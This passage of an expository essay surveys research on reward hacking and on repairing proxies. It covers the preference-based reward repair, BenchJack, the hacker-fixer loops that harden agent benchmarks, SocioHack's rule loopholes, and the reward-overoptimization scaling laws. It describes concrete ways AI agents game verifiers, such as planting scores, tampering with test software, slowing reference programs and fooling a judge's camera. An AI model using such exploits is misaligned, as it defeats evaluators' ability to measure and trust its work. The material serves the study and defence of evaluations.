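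If the system raises revenue and engagement equally, the total reaches its maximum of 20 when all four levels are 5. If nobody changes the proxy, the system continues until revenue and engagement are at 7 and the other two are at 1, where the total is back at 16 and falling. A distance of 3 from the start is safe because revenue and engagement stay below 4 and the other two stay above 4, so every trade moves resources to where they do more good. The person can therefore wait up to three days before changing the proxy if the system moves one unit a day, but only about seven hours if it moves ten.

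The safe distance also shrinks as the process continues. When the levels are 4, 4, 5.8 and 5.8, the same reasoning gives a safe distance of only about 0.9, so a three-day schedule that met the condition at the start no longer does. The guarantee can also end before the system reaches the best state. If the proxy has room for two features, the guarantee ends once the three most sensitive features are equally sensitive, as they are at levels of 3, 3, 3 and 8.5, where the total is 17.5 out of a possible 20. To guarantee the best outcome, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had to add a second assumption, that the system leaves every feature outside the proxy untouched.

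In this model, a person can keep pace with a powerful system if the system is slow enough to supervise and does not interfere with updates, and if the person knows which features matter most at every update.

### Learning the repair from comparisons

The designers in that model know what they value and only have to say it again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, studied people who can't write down what they value but can recognize the better of two results. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the designer's original proxy and adds a learned correction:

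$$\hat{r}_{t+1}(s, a, s') = \hat{r}_{\text{proxy}}(s, a, s') + g_t(s, a, s').$$

Here $s$ is a situation, $a$ an action, $s'$ the situation that follows, and $g_t$ the correction after round $t$, which a neural network computes. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy to score as highly as possible on the current reward.
2. Record runs of this policy and of a *reference policy*, such as an older system or a set of simple rules.
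3. Ask a judge which run in each pair is better.
4. Refit the correction to all the judgements so far, and start again.

Many corrections would fit the same judgements. If the judge prefers run A to run B but the proxy ranks them the other way, the method could raise A's score or lower B's. It favours lowering B's, on the theory that most reward hacking comes from a proxy that scores something bad too highly. Where the proxy already ranks a pair correctly, the method favours leaving the scores unchanged. Both preferences weaken over successive rounds, in case the theory is wrong.

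An invented example with five policies illustrates the repair loop. A cleaning robot earns points from a dust sensor, and the reference policy is to clean two of the three rooms. To keep the arithmetic simple, each repair changes the score of one policy.

| Policy | True score | Original proxy | After repair 1 | After repair 2 | After repair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean all three rooms | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
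| Clean two rooms (reference) | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Clean only around the sensor | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Sweep dust under the rug | 2 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Cover the sensor | 0 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the first round the robot covers the sensor, which scores 12. The judge prefers the reference, so the repair cuts that score to 4, just below the reference's 5. The robot then sweeps dust under the rug, and after the second repair it cleans only around the sensor. After the third repair the highest-scoring policy is to clean all three rooms. The judge prefers this to the reference, and the proxy already ranks the two correctly, so nothing changes and the loop ends at the best policy.

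The final proxy is also unhackable on this list, because it never ranks a policy above a truly better one. This would no longer hold if the robot could mix policies at random. Cleaning all three rooms half the time and covering the sensor the other half would average 5.5 on the proxy, ranking above the reference, even though its true score would be 5 and the reference's is 6. This does no harm, because the robot would still choose to clean everything, which scores 7 on the proxy.

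Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved a general version of this ending. If training produces the same policy two rounds in a row, then

$$J_r(\pi^{*}_{\hat{r}_t}) \ge J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

so the true score of the trained policy is at least as high as the reference's. The proof is short. In the earlier round, the judge compared every run of the policy with every run of the reference, and the repaired reward fits all those judgements. The policy is the best one under the repaired reward, which therefore ranks none of its runs below any run of the reference. The judge must then have ranked them the same way, and the judge is always right.

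The theorem guarantees a policy at least as good as the reference, but not the best policy. If cleaning all three rooms had stirred up dust and earned only 4.5 on the original proxy, the same three repairs would have left the reference with the highest proxy score, 5. The loop would have stopped at a true score of 6, and the robot would never have tried the policy with a true score of 10. The paper includes its own small example in which the loop stops short of the best choice. The theorem also doesn't prove that the policy will ever stop changing. It rules out hacking only between the trained policy and the reference, so the proxy may still rank other policies wrongly.

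### Tests of automatic repair

The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks with known exploits. A pandemic policy system kept lockdowns tight when infections were low, because its proxy ignored the political damage they caused. An insulin dosing system saved money at the expense of the patient's health. Self-driving cars raised the average speed on a highway by blocking the on-ramp. In a small grid game, an agent meant to water tomatoes stood at a sprinkler that made them look watered.

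A program that knew the true reward made the judgements, with random errors that were most common when two runs were close in quality. Each round used 361 comparisons in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. The competing methods either learned a reward from scratch or repaired the proxy in other ways. Over nine repetitions, the method beat every competing method by a statistically significant margin in at least one round in every task except traffic. Once the comparisons had begun, no competing method significantly beat it in any task. It ended above the reference policy in all four.

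Learning from scratch was unstable. After about 1,800 comparisons in the tomato game, one rival method had learned that runs with more tomato visits were better, so it rewarded every visit. The agent then stayed at a single tomato, which meant the comparisons had replaced the exploit in the designers' proxy with a new one.

Some of the results concern how much information a repair needs. The method worked about as well when the reference policy was a randomly initialized network, so the reference policy doesn't have to behave well. It failed in the tomato game when the starting proxy was random, so the starting proxy has to be partly right. When the proxy wrongly penalized three of the nine tomatoes, the method recovered but needed more comparisons.

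These are good results for patching, but the "judge" in every task was a calculation from the true reward, and no people took part. The theorem also doesn't quite describe the experiments. It requires error-free judgements based on how far each run falls short of the best possible play, whereas the simulated judge compared total scores and sometimes erred.

### A more capable robot

Now suppose a new version of the cleaning robot can play the sensor a recording of a clean house, which the old version could not do. Playing the recording has a true score of 0 but earns 14 on the repaired proxy, because no earlier judgement concerned it. The robot stops cleaning, although nobody has changed the metric. The judge sees the dirty house, a fourth repair lowers the recording's proxy score from 14 to 4, and the robot goes back to cleaning all three rooms.

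With the repair rule in the table, a fixed list of policies can't keep the loop going forever, because each repair permanently demotes one policy and the list has an end. Greater capability lengthens the list. If each new version of the robot can find three new exploits and each takes one round to repair, the designers need at least three rounds between versions. A sensor mounted where the robot could not reach it would have been a redesign, and it would have ruled out both the cover and the recording before the robot could do either. (The correction in the real method can also spread to similar behaviour, because a neural network computes it, so one repair may close more than one exploit.)

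The researchers trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repairs. Results stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but performance eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. The repaired insulin reward was adequate for the amount of training used to find its flaws, but longer training exposed others that would need further repair. The researchers advise training new policies for the same length of time as during the repairs, which in effect caps the optimizer.

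Skalse and colleagues similarly concluded from the theory that, in practice, designers must prevent hacking by restricting the set of possible policies or limiting optimization. They recommend using learned rewards to train a system in a controlled setting, then checking it before deployment.

### Judges who can tell, and failures that do no harm

Suppose instead that the robot's recording also reaches the camera through which the judge watches the house. The judge sees three clean rooms and prefers this run to the reference. The proxy already ranks this run higher too, so it isn't repaired. The robot does the same in the next round, and the loop ends as it did when the robot cleaned everything, but with a true score of 0 instead of 10. The theorem doesn't apply because it assumes the judge is always right, and the designers can't tell from the loop itself that this assumption is false.

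More comparisons would not fix this, because a judge whom the robot has deceived makes the same error every time. Random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested random errors in the tomato game and found that slightly noisier judgements made no difference. Performance suffered when they doubled the noise, so that a pair the judge had ranked correctly 90 percent of the time was ranked correctly only 75 percent of the time.

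The proofs also give little weight to losses before the loop ends. In the table, the robot's true scores in the first three rounds were 0, 2 and 3, against 6 for the reference, which is a total shortfall of 13 points with one run per round. With 19 runs per round, as in the traffic and tomato tasks, the shortfall would be 247 points. A second theorem in the paper does count these losses, for a version of the method that explores more deliberately. The total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds about doubles the total, and the average loss per round shrinks. The researchers tested this in three random environments with 729 policies each, over 50,000 rounds, and the shortfall grew more slowly than the square root in the second half. They had to use a much narrower margin of uncertainty than the theorem prescribes,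 because with the prescribed margin the method never ruled out any policy in a feasible number of rounds. The version used in the four main tasks did not explore in this way, so the bound doesn't cover it.

The square-root bound depends on a cap on how much any single run can gain or lose. That cap is reasonable if the worst a robot can do is leave a room dusty, but not if it can burn the house down in the first round, leaving nothing to repair in the second.

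*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies the case in which designers may get no chance to correct an objective after the first attempt. In its model, designers send a system information about what they want. The system uses this to build an objective that depends only on outcomes, then pursues it with full knowledge of its environment. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable system almost always causes a catastrophe unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information. Random or simple behaviour is safe in the same model because doing great damage takes competence. For example, an untrained program with access to a power company's code would struggle to get a single change accepted.

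This result also applies to patches written before release, since a hundred of them amount to one longer message. It may not apply to patches made after release. The model assumes that the objective reflects only what the designers value and nothing they have learned from the system's environment, whereas a repair made after watching the robot cover its sensor uses that kind of knowledge. But the designers can make that repair only if the first failure leaves them able to. Marklund and colleagues also show that, in their model, limiting the system's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

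## Experiments that patch a test and attack it again

Gaming a benchmark rarely does lasting damage, so researchers can patch one and attack it again repeatedly. A benchmark is a set of automatically scored tasks that AI developers use to compare models, and sometimes to train them. Many benchmarks now test *agents*, AI systems that work on a computer by running commands, editing files or browsing the web. A *verifier*, which is a program or judge, then decides whether the agent did the task and awards the score. That score is a proxy for the target, which is the work itself.

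In 2026, three groups of researchers patched tests or rules and had AI models attack them again. On one benchmark, the patches stopped every attack the researchers tried, but on another, most of the known attacks still worked. In a simulation of written regulations, the models were still finding new loopholes after 100 rounds.

### Ten benchmarks, one patch and a second attack

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for exploits in a benchmark. The system first maps how the benchmark runs and where the tested agent's output reaches the verifier. It then searches the code for eight types of flaw, drawn from earlier cases of cheating, such as answers stored where the tested agent can read them or a verifier that trusts a results file the tested agent could have written. Finally, it writes an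 exploit meant to get the highest possible score without doing any of the work, then runs and improves it until it works on as many tasks as possible. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way, may not alter the verifier beforehand, and may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws in ten benchmarks covering software engineering, web browsing, desktop use and other work. Its exploits reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten. On AgentBench, which mixes several types of task, the exploit succeeded on all 300 tasks in one database group and none of the other 603. Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor guide to how easily an agent can game the score. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI stopped using in 2026,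 the same submission made the test software report success on every task.

A second coding agent then patched each benchmark against the exploit and the listed flaws. When Wang and colleagues replayed the original exploit, its hack rate fell to near zero on almost every benchmark. But when they ran BenchJack again on the patched versions, the new attack's hack rate was less than half the original rate on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, the web-browsing benchmark WebArena, the desktop benchmark OSWorld, and SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, remained highly vulnerable.

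Replaying the old exploit has the same weakness as testing a boat-race rule on old recordings. AgentBench shows this, even though it counts as one of the four successes. After the patch, the hack rate fell from 33 to 15 percent and the database tasks withstood the new exploit, but it worked on 135 operating-system tasks that the first one had not affected. Some of the scripts that check those tasks have always run in an environment the agent controls, but the first exploit relied on a different flaw.

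### Why separating the agent from the verifier matters

In many of the benchmarks that failed the second attack, the verifier runs in the same *container* (a closed-off software environment) where the agent has just worked, often with administrator rights. The agent could therefore have altered anything the verifier relies on, including the test files, the programs that run them and the file that holds the score. A spot patch protects only one of these at a time, so the agent can attack any of the others or tamper with the protection itself.

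The patch to FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very long coding tasks, added a six-step clean-up before each test. Among other things, the clean-up deleted any score the agent had written in advance and looked for an untampered copy of the software that runs the test. The second attack still earned full marks on all 17 tasks. In several cases the test script crashed before it reached the clean-up, so the planted score survived. Where the clean-up did run, it accepted a copy of the software that the agent itself had set aside. Wang and colleagues concluded that FrontierSWE needs a separate container for the verifier, with the tests hidden from the agent. They describe flaws of this sort as "design choices to be undone" rather than bugs to patch.

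Running the verifier separately from the agent and accepting only answers in a fixed format closes most of these routes at once. The agent can still submit a misleading answer, but it can no longer rewrite the test. This redesign also removes exploits nobody has thought of.

Keeping a test's answers off the agent's machine doesn't protect them if the agent can find them elsewhere. MLE-bench tests agents on 75 machine-learning competitions built from public data. Its patches moved the hidden answers out of the agent's container, but the test rows kept identifiers from the original public datasets, so an agent could look up the answers online. The patches left internet access open because agents need it to reach the language models that drive them. The second attack won 74 of the 75 competitions, as many as the first.

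The patch kept the exploit from winning gold in only one competition. It required a submission to beat the gold-medal cut-off, where equalling it had previously been enough. The cut-off in that competition was already a perfect score, so the exploit got silver, as would an honest agent with a perfect solution.

Separating the agent from the grader also doesn't explain every result. SWE-bench Pro runs the agent's code in the same container as its grading scripts, yet it was one of the four benchmarks that improved. Wang and colleagues credit a combination of features, including isolation, deterministic scoring, and a strict answer format.

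### Three rounds on the four better benchmarks

The researchers next ran a longer experiment on the four benchmarks that had improved. In each round, BenchJack attacked the latest version, and if it succeeded, the defending agent studied the exploit and patched the benchmark again. They planned to stop when BenchJack could no longer produce a working exploit, or when only a redesign could remove the remaining flaws. The hack rate fell in every round. After three rounds, it was below 10 percent on all four benchmarks and zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

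These figures are encouraging, but the researchers chose the four benchmarks because a single patch had already worked on them, and they left out the other six, where it had mostly failed. The attacker and defender also used the same coding agent, Claude Code, so both would have missed any exploit beyond its ability. The loop never had an honest agent try the patched tasks, so the falling hack rates don't show how much legitimate work the patches blocked.

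### A hacker, a fixer and a solver

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first measured how many of 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks could be hacked. They told three leading models to find shortcuts past the verifiers without showing them the verifiers' code. The verifiers passed 4,848 attempts, and a model acting as judge classed 75 percent of those as hacks. The hacks affected 323 tasks, or 16 percent of the total. The researchers checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand and found no false alarms.

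Their count for Terminal Bench 2.0 was 13 of 89 tasks, whereas BenchJack's exploit for Terminal Bench worked on almost all of them. Much of the gap probably exists because BenchJack reads the verifier's code before it attacks. A benchmark's hack rate therefore depends on the attacker's information as well as its skill.

Many tasks had more than one weakness. One asked the agent to set up a virtual display that supports three screen sizes. Agents passed by installing empty packages under the right names, by starting a dummy process that looked like the display software, or by replacing the program that reports the screen sizes. A patch against any one of these leaves the other two open, so the researchers designed a loop that keeps attacking. Before it starts, a solver gets up to four attempts at the original task, and the researchers exclude any task it can't pass. Each round then has three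 steps:

1. **Attack.** The *hacker* has up to three attempts to pass the verifier without doing the task, and learns from its failures. If all three fail, the loop ends and the task counts as robust.
2. **Patch.** The *fixer* studies the successful hack and edits the verifier to block it. It may also decide that the hacker solved the task honestly, in which case it changes nothing.
3. **Check.** The *solver* attempts the patched task honestly. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the patch is undone and the fixer tries again with a record of what went wrong.

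The loop allows up to ten such rounds. The researchers gave the defending side two further advantages. For the first eight rounds, the hacker could read the verifier's code, which real test-takers can't. Fixers working on different tasks also shared their patches, so a repair to testing software that many tasks use could spread to all of them.

Reading the code helped the hacker find an exploit in one task on KernelBench, which rewards agents for writing fast code for graphics processors. The score is the reference program's running time divided by the agent's, so the hacker slowed the reference down and got a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. A stronger model without access to the code did not find this exploit in 49 attempts.

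### Weaker defenders against stronger attackers

The hacker and the fixer both ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model. To test the patched verifiers, Zhong and colleagues used the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro and, on KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7. These outside attackers could not see the verifier and worked either from a description of a published exploit or with no hint at all. The researchers tested 77 tasks on Terminal Bench but only one matrix-multiplication task on KernelBench, because all 100 KernelBench tasks share the same verifier. There were 15 published exploits for KernelBench and 8 for Terminal Bench.

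| Share of attempts that pass the verifier | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal Bench, before | Terminal Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without a hint, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Attacks without a hint, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Honest solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

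On KernelBench, a weaker model built defences that stopped every tested attack by two stronger ones. This suggests that designers can make up for less skill with more information. A run without access to the code or shared patches supports this reading. The loop ended after two rounds because the hacker found no new exploits, but Claude Opus 4.7 then broke the resulting verifier in 61 percent of its attempts without a hint, the same rate as for the original.

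The test covered only strong attackers who could not see the verifier's code or learn from failed attempts against the patched version. The researchers generated the KernelBench attacks once and rescored the same submissions against each successive verifier. They argue that this is equivalent to attacking afresh, since an attacker who sees neither the verifier nor its verdict would submit the same thing. That is reasonable for a one-off evaluation, but in training a model can learn from its scores which attempts got through, and adapt.

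The loop did not produce the 98 percent acceptance rate for honest solutions on KernelBench unaided. To save effort, the researchers had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. The reference never used a standard function through which most agents load their code, so the fixer could block that function along with the exploits without failing the check. The final verifier stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution. The researchers then showed the fixer model one of the rejected honest solutions and asked for the smallest possible correction. After one such request, the model loosened two checks, which restored the acceptance rate while the success rate of the known exploits stayed at zero.

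A low hack rate in the intermediate rounds could be misleading. After round 5, the unrelaxed verifier let through no unhinted attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it accepted no honest solutions either. When the researchers loosened the two checks, honest solutions passed again, but so did 61 percent of the attacks. The researchers could not loosen the checks without letting attacks back in until round 8.

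### Terminal Bench

Terminal Bench used a language model as the solver throughout, and the gains were smaller. The hack rate for unhinted attacks fell by more than half, a substantial improvement against a stronger attacker. The eight known exploits, which all tamper with software that the verifier depends on, were much harder to stop. The most effective one leaves a program running in the background until the tests appear, and its success rate fell from 87 percent to 73 percent. At least one of the eight worked on every task before the repairs and on 92 percent of tasks afterwards.

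Patching could also make a verifier easier to exploit. When the hacker could not read the verifier's code but fixers still shared patches, the success rate of the known exploits rose from 43 to 51 percent, counting only attempts that a judge model confirmed as hacks. The researchers suggest that the hacker never found this type of attack by itself, so the fixers did not defend against it, and that the code they added gave attackers more to tamper with.

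The patches lowered the pass rate of honest attempts by about 11 percentage points, a drop that is unlikely to be chance. If 100 of 1,000 attempts were unhinted attacks and the rest were honest, the patched verifiers would stop about 22 more attacks than the originals and reject about 98 more honest solutions. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a false pass is than a false failure, and on how common cheating is. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the loop preserves the solver's performance, which fits the corrected KernelBench verifier better than Terminal Bench. In one task, for example, the fixer added a test of the mathematics behind a statistical model. The test blocked agents that faked a success signal, but it also rejected honest agents that had fixed the model slightly differently.

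Some tasks cannot be fixed by patching the test. One asks the agent to erase a file securely by overwriting it several times. Inside the container, overwriting a file and deleting it normally leave the same visible state, so no test of that state can distinguish them. The researchers say such tasks need a different evaluation infrastructure.

### Patching written rules

Verifiers are programs, and a fixer can test a change within minutes. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studies the same cycle of patching and attack in regulations. Its sandbox, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Of these, 32 are based on real regulations, with the amendments that later closed their loopholes removed. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the remaining 20 move those planted cases to invented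 worlds so that a model can't rely on familiar institutions.

In each round, a language model reads the rules, the scoring system and all the patches so far. Its instructions are to score highly but not to look for loopholes, and it writes six plans in ordinary prose. A second model, the simulator, turns each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences and adds up the points. A plan that breaks a patch earns nothing in training. Other plans earn 0.5, or 1 if they beat the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for their rank among the six. The system then trains the first model on these rewards by reinforcement learning. For every loophole that worked, the system adds a new prohibition to the rules for the next round.

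After ten rounds on the historical regulations, the trained model's plans had exploited the gaps that 61.25 percent of the real amendments closed. In the airline case, a single plan combined enough ticketing tricks to exploit the gaps closed by nine of the ten amendments.

Training and patch pressure account for only part of this result. Sixty plans drawn at once from the original model, with no further training or patches, covered 54 percent. In the invented worlds, this method covered 61 percent, compared with 52 percent for training. The historical loopholes are also public, and the model may have read about many of them.

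Liu and colleagues also ran a longer experiment, which continued for 100 rounds on five of the historical rule systems and matters more for whether patches can keep pace.

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
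| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |

Loopholes kept accumulating until the end, but the patches made them less effective. Scores mostly peaked early, and in the final round the pass rate for new plans was zero in four of the five systems and 17 percent in the fifth. The researchers also noticed that later plans, even low-scoring ones, often kept the original trick but reworded it to fit the patches better.

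This outcome is largely due to the experiment's design. Each patch adds a sentence to the rules, while the simulator and the scoring system stay fixed. In a social-media example, the scoring system gives one point per 1,000 views and deducts 100 if the platform suspends the account. A patch can prohibit a particular way of collecting views, but views still earn points, so the model still has a reason to look for the nearest unblocked strategy. The researchers also multiplied the deductions by as much as 20, which delayed the first loophole but barely changed how many of the historical loopholes the model eventually found. Nobody in the simulation could change what earned points, so SocioHack tested only added rules, not a redesigned scoring system.

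The simulation also uses models in nearly every role. Gemini 3 Flash simulates the consequences, writes the patches and judges whether a plan matches a real amendment. The researchers checked its work against human annotators. On 100 pairs of plans and amendments, the judge matched the human verdict 93 times. Two annotators agreed with each other on 83 of the pairs, and a third settled the rest. Annotators accepted 90 percent of the simulator's readings of plans, and 86 percent of those where it had recorded any action.

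It is harder to tell whether the trained model learned to exploit the rules or the simulator. When the researchers showed the policy model pairs of plans and asked which would score higher, it was right 54 percent of the time, little better than guessing. They take this as evidence that the model did not exploit the simulator, but the evidence is weak because training can reinforce a habit that raises scores even if the model can't predict them. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of economic damage.

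### Why the results differ

The most successful repairs did more than block the hack that prompted them. Fixers working on 13 other tasks contributed to KernelBench's final verifier. They moved the agent's program and the reference into separate processes and made the test inputs unpredictable, which also closed routes that no hacker had yet tried. On FrontierSWE, by contrast, every patch left the agent and the verifier in the same container, and the hack rate stayed at 100 percent. SocioHack allowed fixers only to add text. On this evidence, the number of rounds matters less than whether the fixer may change the measurement itself.

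The tasks also differ in how precisely anyone can state the target. A KernelBench solution must produce the same output as the reference in less time, and one verifier serves all 100 tasks, so a good repair made for one task helps with all of them. Terminal Bench contains many unrelated tasks, some of which leave no trace that a verifier could inspect. A plan in SocioHack can be any legal course of action that a model can describe. Yudkowsky expected patches to fail in domains so rich that nobody can list all the options. The order of these results fits that expectation, but only loosely, because the three studies used different models and defined success differently.

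Someone also has to verify that no exploits remain, and the studies that report zero offer evidence of very different strength. On WebArena and OSWorld, the agent that had been attacking all along found nothing more. The KernelBench result is stronger evidence because it comes from outside attackers and from exploits that other people had discovered, but the sample is still limited. If an exploit had a 1 percent chance of turning up in any one attempt, 49 unhinted attempts would miss it about 61 percent of the time, while a training run with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly find it.

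In the KernelBench run, the outside attacks had stopped working by round 8. But the hacker inside the loop, which could read the code, was still finding new exploits when the researchers ended the run after 14 rounds.

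## Experiments that change how capable the optimizer or the designer is

The researchers who patched tests and attacked them again mostly left the attacking models unchanged. Others have kept a metric fixed and made the optimizer stronger, or given the designer more data or help from AI systems. These experiments give more direct evidence on whether the capability gap widens.

### Larger agents and sudden shifts

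Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed proxies for the true reward in four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. They trained agents of many sizes on each proxy, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. They could also compute the true reward, which the agents never received.

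On five of the nine proxies, the more capable agents scored higher on the proxy and lower on the target. On four of those five, the drop was sudden. Agents below a certain size behaved acceptably, and agents above it switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call these switches phase transitions.

In one traffic task, the target was a short average commute and the proxy was average speed. The agent controlled a few cars that had to join a highway full of simulated human drivers. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the others a little, but larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, but the stopped cars made no progress. A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning of this.

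Two further results complicate the picture. Hacking appeared even where proxy and true reward rose and fell together in most runs, so a designer who checks that a proxy correlates with the target has not shown that it is safe to optimize. But greater capability did no harm on the other four proxies. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible and took the game's own score as the target. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also earned points. (Some agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start while the clock ran on.)

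The researchers also tried to catch the bad agents automatically. They gave three simple detectors a small trusted agent for comparison and measured how often each detector rated a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one. Guessing would score 50 percent. One detector reached 89 percent on a traffic task and 45 percent on the pandemic task. Another reached 88 percent on the pandemic task and 57 percent on a different traffic task. These figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 agents to classify, but no detector worked well on every task. The agents also hadn't been trained against the detectors, as a developer would have to expect if a detector were built into the reward.

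### How far a designer can push a learned score

Many AI developers train language models on the score of a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a developer optimizes harder for such a score. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the target. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements and used them as proxies.

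They applied pressure in two ways, through *best-of-n* sampling and through reinforcement learning on the proxy's score. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. They measured pressure by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimized model's answers have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so picking from 1,000 answers gives a $d$ of about 2.4, and picking from 60,000 gives about 3.2.

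Under best-of-n, the true reward followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial gain per unit of pressure, and $\beta$ reflects how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, even as the proxy's score keeps rising. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for 60,000 answers.

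The table works the curve for $\alpha = 1$ and three invented values of $\beta$.

| Pressure $d$ | True reward, $\beta = 0.1$ | True reward, $\beta = 0.05$ | True reward, $\beta = 0.025$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 20 | −20 | 0 | 10 |

With $\beta$ at 0.1, true reward peaks at 2.5 when the designer stops at $d = 5$. An optimizer that pushes to $d = 10$ loses the entire gain. To make $d = 10$ the best stopping point, the designer has to halve $\beta$ to 0.05, and the next doubling requires another halving. All these peaks lie beyond the pressure that the best-of-n experiments reached. Larger proxies had a lower $\beta$, but it fell roughly with the logarithm of their size, so each further reduction required multiplying the size of the proxy.

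How quickly optimization pressure doubles depends on the method. Starting from the best of 1,000 answers, doubling $d$ would take about 50 billion answers, so running the same model more often adds very little. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so training for twice as long about doubles $d$. The true reward followed a gentler curve, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, which peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak is at about 2.7, and moving it to twice that value means cutting $\beta$ to about 0.37, a reduction of about a quarter instead of the half needed for best-of-n sampling. Values of $d$ are not comparable between the two methods because they use up divergence at such different rates.

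A larger language model did not over-optimize more than a smaller one. Gao and colleagues optimized models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, and the true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model for both. The traffic agents appeared to show the opposite, but their larger networks could do things that the smaller ones could not, whereas the larger language model mainly began with better answers and had less to gain. The comparison also covered only two sizes. The researchers doubted that their models were powerful enough to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and warned that the curves may no longer hold once models are.

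The same formula gives an estimate of what repeated repair can do. Suppose the designer trains a fresh proxy $k$ times along the way, and each round covers a distance of $d/k$. The true reward is then

$$R(d) = d\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right).$$

The distance the optimizer moves per round determines whether repair keeps pace. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, pushing a single proxy to $d = 8$ leaves the true reward slightly below zero, while dividing the same distance into four rounds raises it to 5.2. If the optimizer goes to $d = 16$, eight rounds bring the reward to 10.5. Repair therefore keeps pace as long as the number of rounds grows in proportion to the optimization pressure, which is close to what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved about how often a person must update a proxy. But Gao and colleagues derived this formula without testing it. It assumes that every new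 proxy is as good as the last, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

### What more data buys

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the curves to methods that learn directly from people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Using GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for the target, it found that the reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods too, so removing the explicit score did not prevent overoptimization.

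Gao and his colleagues could not say precisely how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied a rule. If $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the divergence (the square of $d$), the gain in true reward is at most about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min(K, \log M)},$$

where $\sigma$ is how widely the answers vary in true quality. The reasoning is simple. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, and about any other answer the designer knows nothing. So the optimizer can do no better than pick the best of those $2M$, and the best of many random draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further pressure has no information left to use.

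If $K$ doubles, the designer has to square the number of comparisons to keep pace, for example from 1,000 to a million. Doubling $d$ quadruples $K$, which would raise the number from 1,000 to a trillion. For best-of-n, $K$ is roughly $\log n - 1$, so the comparisons need only grow in proportion to the number of answers. A designer can therefore keep up with an optimizer that samples more answers, but may not be able to keep up with one that trains for longer.

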